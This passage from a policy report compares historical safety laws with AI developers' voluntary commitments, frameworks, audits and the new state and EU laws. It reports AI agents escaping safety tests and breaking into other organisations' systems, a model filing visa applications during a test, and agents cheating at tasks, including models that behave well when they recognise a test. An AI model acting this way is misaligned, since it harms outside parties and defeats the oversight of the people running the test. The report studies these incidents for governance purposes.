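The law also followed an unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely whatever Congress did. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports more than 700 deaths from explosions in the eight months before the law. In 1853 a supporter wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the law took effect. Estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply about ten deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1853, including crew, but nearly 140 in 1859, so the first year made the law look more effective than it was.

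Scholars disagree about why the 1852 law worked better than the 1838 law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026), a law review article on lessons for AI, stresses the 1852 law's detailed technical standards. It compares the vague 1838 law to SB 1047, a California AI bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that left many details to a state agency. Mashaw gives more credit to the 1852 law's permanent inspectors, who could make rules and withdraw licences. The law's technical content was less advanced than French rules from 1823, and Congress had halved the test pressure that its scientific advisers recommended. The detailed standards and permanent inspectors were introduced together, so the accident figures cannot separate their effects. But the 1852 law also left many details to an expert board, which suggests that delegation itself was not the 1838 law's weakness.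 The 1838 law had left the details to inspectors whom the owners chose and paid.

Inspection remained uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress responded in 1871 with a more centralised inspection service, but that service also deteriorated. In 1904 a fire on the *General Slocum* killed about a thousand people in New York. An official letter, published by the U.S. Coast Guard with the report on the disaster, then ordered an investigation of the whole service. According to the letter, the head of the service had to rely chiefly on the "fidelity and energy" of local officials.

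### Railway couplers

American railway workers used to join freight cars by standing between them, guiding a link into its socket as the cars met and dropping a pin through it. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that in 1893 coupling and uncoupling killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753, or about one in 20.

An automatic coupler locks when two cars bump together, so nobody has to stand between them. It works only if both cars have compatible couplers, and American railways constantly hauled one another's cars. If 25 per cent of cars have automatic couplers and cars meet at random, only about 6 per cent of couplings are automatic (0.25 × 0.25). If 90 per cent of cars have them, 81 per cent of couplings are automatic.

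Suppose that fitting a car with the device costs $20 and saves its owner $50 if every other car has it too. If only a fraction *x* of the others have it, the saving is $50*x*, so the owner gains by fitting the car if *x* is above 0.4 and loses if it is below. This is a coordination problem, unlike the six-company example, where each company did better by holding back even when all the others acted. The railways needed a common design and confidence that the others would use it.

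The railways' technical body, the Master Car Builders' Association, chose a coupler of the type invented by Eli Janney as its standard in the late 1880s, after years of competing patents. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, says that railways began installing the new equipment after 1888, partly because it also raised productivity. By 1893 perhaps a quarter of cars had automatic couplers.

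Adoption was slow partly because accidents cost the railways so little. Surveys from about 1900 found that employers paid the families of only about half of workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. In the example, if half of the $50 saving comes from preventing injuries that the railway doesn't have to pay for, it saves only $25 and will wait until 80 per cent of other cars have the device. Conflicting state laws added to the confusion, and some in the industry began to want a national rule.

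In March 1893, Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. From January 1898, it prohibited railways from using any car in interstate traffic that did not couple automatically on impact. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. The law specified what a coupler had to do but did not prescribe a particular design. It let the railways' association set the standard height of the drawbars that held the couplers, and required the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, to set it if the association failed to. The Commission could also extend the 1898 deadline, and it did so until August 1900.

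McDonald's figures give these rates for trainmen:

| Year | Killed in coupling, per 1,000 trainmen | Injured in coupling, per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The death rate had fallen by almost half by 1897, before the requirement took effect. Railways were fitting couplers ahead of the deadline, but the largest drop came between 1893 and 1894, when a depression cut traffic. The injury figures are better evidence for the law, because they kept falling steeply as the deadline arrived and traffic recovered. Railways also became better at reporting accidents, so the figures may understate the improvement.

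Britain offers a rough comparison, since its railways kept manual couplings. Aldrich reports that between 1889 and 1901 the death rate from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen in the United States, and from 0.94 to 0.74 in Britain. If the American rate would otherwise have fallen by the same 0.20 as Britain's, automatic couplers prevented about 0.75 deaths per thousand, or more than 150 a year among the 209,000 American trainmen of 1901. This estimate includes deaths prevented by couplers that railways would have installed without a law. American railways also started with a higher death rate, so other improvements may have reduced deaths more there than in Britain.

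The act made coupling and braking safer but did little about other hazards, and trainmen's work stayed very dangerous. Deaths from coupling and braking together fell by 2.17 per thousand, but deaths from all causes fell by only 1.17, so other accidents must have become more common or better recorded.

Some AI safety measures, like railway couplers, become more useful as more companies adopt them. A common format for incident reports is one example, and once most developers use it, the rest have little reason to refuse. A law with small penalties can do a lot of good for such measures by setting a date and assuring each company that the others will adopt them too. Delaying a release for tests is different, because a developer can gain by skipping the delay.

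### Proof before sale in medicine

American drug makers faced little regulation at first. Lindsey recounts that the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required accurate labels but no proof that a medicine was safe or worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover false promises of a cure. Doctors tried to make up for the weak regulation themselves. From 1905 to 1955, a council of the American Medical Association reviewed drugs, and the association's journals refused advertisements for those that failed.

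In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the drug's American distributor for better evidence of safety, and it never reached the US market, although the company had given samples to doctors. The scandal helped bring about the drug amendments of October 1962, which required companies to wait for the FDA's explicit approval and provide well-controlled studies showing that a drug worked.

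Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the 1938 law had already given Kelsey the power to hold it back. The episode is therefore strong evidence for checking safety before sale, but it provides little evidence on whether requiring proof of efficacy was worthwhile.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the whole shortfall on the amendments, because a statistical model fitted to the earlier years, using the size of the drug market, predicted that the old rate would continue. Peltzman also argued that the law saved patients little money because doctors had already been dropping useless drugs quickly. On this estimate, the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10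 per cent tax on medicines.

But the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and a model based on market size could not account for easy discoveries running out. Thalidomide itself also made companies and doctors more cautious. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline had the same effect in the United States, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two, which means they roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

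The comparison is also between a statute and a voluntary scheme. From 1964 until 1971, British drug makers submitted new medicines to a Committee on Safety of Drugs that had no legal powers, and promised not to sell against its advice. The committee judged safety and did not require separate proof of efficacy. It may have slowed British companies too, so the doubling measures only the extra cost of the American system over the British one.

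Critics of Peltzman also ask how many of the missing drugs would have worked. The amendments applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938, so the agency reviewed their effectiveness. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31 per cent) ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors had already rejected such drugs. If 31 per cent of the 41 new drugs a year before 1962 were also ineffective, blocking them all would have left 28 a year, but only 16 appeared. On these rough figures, ineffective drugs account for about half of the fall, and the rest is either a loss of useful drugs or a decline that would have happened anyway. The reviewed products included many mixtures of older ingredients, so the true share of ineffective new drugs may have been lower.

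Late approvals harm patients, as missing drugs do. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that in the decade after the amendments, many more medicines were available only in Britain than only in the United States. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol for high blood pressure in 1976, years after British doctors had started prescribing it for this. But delay also spared Americans a related drug, practolol, which damaged some British patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than people who would have lived if a good one had arrived earlier, so an agency that wants to avoid blame will tend to be too slow.

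Part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more staff and work to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the resulting faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. An AI agency that could block releases would likewise do less damage if it had enough experts to decide quickly.

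Estimates of the losses from drug regulation don't apply directly to AI. Under the main proposals for testing frontier models, developers would have to show that risks are acceptable, not that a model is useful, and tests would take weeks or months rather than years. But a model can become outdated within months, so even a short delay may use up much of its useful life. The harm from a bad release also differs, because a dangerous drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a model may help an attacker injure anyone. For example, a month's delay that cost society $2 billion in lost benefits would be worthwhile only if testing cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 2 percentage points.

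### The limits of historical comparison

Most of these laws followed a disaster, so their effects are easy to overrate. As with inspections that follow a bad year, some of the later improvement may have happened anyway. Disasters are also a poor guide to which risks are largest. Langlois and colleagues calculate that, per mile travelled, boiler explosions killed steamboat travellers at a rate of the same order as car accidents for most of the twentieth century. The coupler law is a partial exception to the pattern of laws following disasters, since coupling accidents killed men one at a time. The Interstate Commerce Commission's first accident statistics, from 1889, were part of the case for it.

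Legislators also learn from disasters what to regulate. By 1852 Congress had 14 years of experience with a failed law, and it had a scientific study in which researchers had deliberately blown up boilers. Legislators who want to prevent the first AI catastrophe have less evidence for choosing which tests to require.

Technology makes the comparison even harder, because it improves while legislators debate a law, and the law itself can speed it up. The number of patents for steam gauges jumped after the 1852 law required them. Subtracting the earlier trend, as Langlois and colleagues did, or comparing with Britain partly solves this problem, but neither method can show what American steamboat owners or railways would have done if Congress had not regulated them.

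The famous laws of 1852 and 1893 are not a fair sample either, and studying only them would lead people to expect too much from new safety laws. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed steamboat safety laws before Congress did, but Mashaw notes that these achieved little because they had little substance or did not apply to boats that crossed state lines. Aldrich describes most early state commissions for railways, mines and factories as weak. Pennsylvania set up the first state mining commission in 1869 and other states followed, yet the death rate in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.5 per thousand workers a year in 1890–94 to 3.5 in 1900–04. Congress added many railway safety rules after 1900, but Aldrich thinks they had little total effect because they dealt with minor risks.

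Opponents of regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It also required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules with steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but they also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s, until it repealed the flag requirement in 1896. Many people have blamed the act for Britain's late start in car making. Lindsey repeats this claim without trying to prove it, and French and German engineers might have led anyway.

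The red flag rule became too strict as the machines changed, but Lindsey points out that California's SB 1047 could have become too loose. The bill covered new models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, ever larger models would have fallen below the cost threshold, and the state agency would have had no power to lower that threshold.

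## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Researchers can judge the effect of the steamboat laws because newspapers and inspectors counted deaths. AI developers have made joint public safety promises only since 2023, and outsiders mostly know whether the companies kept them. The companies have mostly produced the documents they promised, though sometimes late, but they have also rewritten some of the promises that could have burdened them most.

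### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Among other things, they promised to test models before release with help from outsiders, guard unreleased model weights against theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

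Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later checked all 16 signatories. They divided each commitment into specific steps and gave companies credit for the steps they had publicly shown they took. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

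The researchers could score only public information, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Some signatories, such as Adobe, were not frontier developers, so a low score matters less for them. But customers and officials had the same public information, so they could not tell a well-guarded company from a careless one either.

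In July 2023, OpenAI also promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. No outside body was tracking the promise, so the public learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked to a journalist.

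The next joint promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more specific. Sixteen companies from several countries signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and it promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

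Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Some of these had joined after the Seoul summit, so several of the signatories had none. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that deadline, and published one in August.

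It was harder to tell whether a company was following its framework. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety information. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google told Time magazine that it was keeping them. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could prove its case.

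### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, grades developers on a wider range of practices. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company received more than a D for its plans to control AI systems that surpass people.

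The grades warrant some caution because the institute campaigns for slower development and chose the indicators, although it did not award the grades. The gap between the top three and the rest is probably real, but part of it reflects how much each company discloses. The panel has less evidence about companies that ignore the questionnaire, and Chinese companies are subject to national rules that may give them less reason to publish their own. The grades also measure practices, so a developer with weak models could get a D and still pose less danger than one with a C+.

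### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

A safety framework can change what a company does. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protection for such a model, so Anthropic released it with tighter security and filters to block requests for help with such weapons. But about a week earlier, it had amended the policy so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic both improved its protection and changed the rule, and a company that writes its own rules can use either to comply.

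Some frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because it would then add little to the risk. It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said its safeguards would remain stronger than the rival's.

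The argument for these clauses is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, so a clause limited to misuse would be easier to defend. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe in a year. If the danger is misuse by terrorists, a second, similar model adds little risk, because they already have the first. But if the danger is that a developer's own AI agents escape its control, each developer is a separate source of risk, and a second one as careless as the first would raise the chance to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent.

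Under these clauses, one careless developer can also loosen the promises of several others, even if it made none itself. The pledges in Han and colleagues' race model have the same weakness when one company refuses to join.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge to stop if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

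According to Time, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. If three developers had the same policy and each thought another was slightly ahead, none would have to delay.

The stated reason is plausible, since a lone pause can fail in this way, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. By 2026 the company had much more revenue to lose, and the models that might trigger a pause were much closer. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors affected the decision.

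### The incidents of 2026

In the best-known AI accident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a safety test and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by early August OpenAI had published an account of how the agents had coordinated.

Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed a testing incident. In October, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested. That incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force.

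These accidents make it harder to score how well companies keep their promises. The models escaped while the companies were testing them, as they had promised since 2023 to do. A scorecard that gives credit for testing would therefore count the Hugging Face test as a success.

The New York Times, citing company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to Duball's summary of the report, executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is right, a manager who listened to the staff might have protected Hugging Face better than the written framework did.

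A law firm and an advocacy group have since filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. They allege that OpenAI violated a California computer-fraud law, and they argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, OpenAI will have to pay for harm to outsiders, which none of its voluntary commitments requires.

OpenAI also imposed a pause on itself in 2026. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that pauses alone avoids the antitrust risk of an agreed pause, but it alone decides what the pause covers and when to end it. The delay is more costly than a statement of principle, since a share sale would raise a great deal of money, but the cost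 is reduced because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

The government's first response was another voluntary arrangement, a framework for frontier models that came out of a White House meeting in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The government kept the text private, so outsiders cannot score companies on whether they follow it. Nolan reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

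### The White House accord

The September accord is public and goes by two names. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as do Basu and Mascellino. Both names refer to the same document, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. The first name describes the companies' promise, while the second uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt on the same day.

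Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, and on 3 December they and the task force set a deadline for each:

| Layer | What each company agreed to have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, with safeguards against unintended hacking | 31 January 2027 |
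| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | 31 January 2027 |

The companies therefore have to find auditors a month before the controls themselves are due. This may be sensible if the auditors help decide what to measure, but an auditor who helped design a control may be reluctant to criticise it later.

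LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord itself as nonbinding, though Trump called it "morally binding". In practice, a deadline without a penalty gives journalists a date on which to ask whether companies have complied.

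The accord is stricter than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible for safety, but weaker on disclosure. In 2023 the companies promised to publish their models' abilities and limits. Under the provisions that Webindia123 reproduces, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish anything. The provisions also set no level of danger at which the company must hold a model back, so a company could meet all four deadlines, receive a damning report and still release the model.

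How well the accord works depends largely on its auditors, whom it does not name, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out. An auditor of technology companies argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord also needs rules for auditors, so that those who do the work properly don't lose business to those who don't. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but the Gujarat experiment supports the argument. Auditors there reported far more honestly once the polluting plants no longer chose and paid them.

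Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, but thought that the accord left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. It is too early to say whether the companies have kept to the accord, because the first deadline is at the end of December.

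In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others also signed the Dumfries House Principles. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts policy conferences, drafted them. LaCasse reports that the ten principles commit developers to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment.

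It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and compliance with them would be very hard to score. Whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December is a matter of fact, but fair-minded people could disagree indefinitely about whether it has been prudent. The principles may still be useful to employees, who can quote them to a manager.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Two developers gave outsiders access before the accord's deadline. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, carrying out Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

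OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Some redaction is necessary, because a full report on a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it. But a company may also redact facts merely because they are embarrassing. Readers would be better protected if assessors could at least say when they disagreed with a redaction. Delay can matter as much as redaction, since developers replace their models within months and a warning about a model is of little use once its successor is on sale. Assessors could also miss a danger if the agreed scope allows them to examine only certain questions.

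This access is still a large improvement on judging companies by their own documents. An outsider working inside a company can see models before release and ask staff what went wrong, which the researchers who scored the 2023 commitments could not do. But the developers choose their assessors, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. Because METR works at both companies, it could notice a problem they share, but its blind spots would also affect both.

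Assessors also need developers' staff to be willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

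Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that it did not object to METR itself. Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. A written rule protecting any good-faith conversation with an assessor would reduce the problem, but a company could withdraw its own rule.

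### How often models cheat

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these difficulties, because an outsider can run them on any public model without the developer's permission. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results on how often AI agents cheat at tasks in 25 scenarios. Some of the results were:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
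|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers had signed the September accord, so a company's signature is almost no help in predicting how its models behave. The developer's name is not a reliable guide either, since one Google model cheated about eight times as often as the other. The Flash model is from Google's line of faster, cheaper models and belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4 Neon. Google may have improved its training between the two, or put more effort into its best model. In either case, a single grade for Google would hide a difference that matters to anyone who uses the cheaper model.

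Small gaps in the table deserve less weight than large ones. If Gray Swan ran each of the 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could come from one unusual task. A score of 62.8 per cent would require cheating in at least 16 scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of tasks.

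Cheating in a test usually harms nobody, but it is a warning sign, much like an unplanned reactor shutdown. An agent that cheats at work might tell a customer that a program works when it does not. It would take further evidence to show that the same agent was more likely to break into a hospital's computers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 cheated least, yet OpenAI's agents caused the year's best-known accident. That accident happened months before GPT-6.2 came out, and OpenAI may have learned from it. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would also get a low score for cheating.

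Regular publication could still influence developers, as accurate news coverage does in the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. A business choosing between two agents can now compare how often they cheat. But developers might train their models on scenarios like Gray Swan's, improving the models' scores more than their behaviour. Gray Swan could partly prevent this by changing the tasks.

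### Why the record cannot settle whether promises reduce harm

No count of harm from frontier AI yet allows a fair comparison between companies. Developers report most accidents themselves, which can make the most careful company look the worst. Suppose two developers each have models break out of tests 20 times in a year. One monitors closely, notices 16 of the escapes and publishes them all. The other notices five and publishes four. The public would see four times as many accidents from the developer with better monitoring. Anthropic's four published cases therefore can't show that it is more careless than a company that has published none.

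Nearly all the leading American developers have made some version of these promises, so there is also no comparison group of similar companies that refused. Chinese developers have made different promises, but their laws, customers and models' abilities differ too, so any difference in conduct could have other causes. Research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, covered thousands of plants, many of them outside the programme.

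Comparing the same companies before and after a promise does not show whether the promise worked. There were no known break-ins by AI agents before the 2023 commitments and several in 2026, but the obvious reason is that models in 2023 were not capable enough to carry them out. Growing abilities could hide a benefit of the promises, just as improving technology could make a useless steamboat law look effective.

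The accidents of 2026 rule out the strongest claim for voluntary commitments, that they are enough to keep developers' models out of other people's computers. The accidents don't establish whether there would have been more of them without the commitments. Companies that had made no commitments might have tested their agents less, which would have meant fewer escapes from tests but also more models on sale with undiscovered dangers.

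## What AI safety laws have done so far

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now legally bind frontier developers. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. All four require developers to tell the public or officials more about safety than the voluntary commitments did. There is no evidence yet that any of them has prevented harm.

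### What the laws require

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

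The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but following the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the act. Developers that sign the safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework, reporting on each model before release, and getting an outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

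SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

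The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, differed more. It allowed fines of up to $30 million and forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to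 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so the law may become stricter.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws. The European column comes from the AI Act and its code.

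| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Under the code; goes to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
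| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

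### The Illinois audits

Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to know about frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

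These rules go further than the White House accord, which doesn't require companies to publish anything. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as under the old system in Gujarat. Gujarat required a change of auditor every few years, but the Illinois act does not. The act also does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, and state officials who ask for the report receive a redacted version.

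The audit also covers compliance with the act, which mostly requires the developer to write a framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance even if the framework is weak. Outside certifiers in the chemical industry checked management practices in much the same way, and researchers found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.

Illinois has until 2028 to improve on this. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and safety researchers rarely have formal audit experience. A small pool would make it harder to replace an honest auditor with a lenient one, but only if the qualified firms all had similar standards.

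### Accidents that fall outside the reporting rules

Developers may not have to report accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which caused no known injuries and little economic damage. SB 53 requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
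- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

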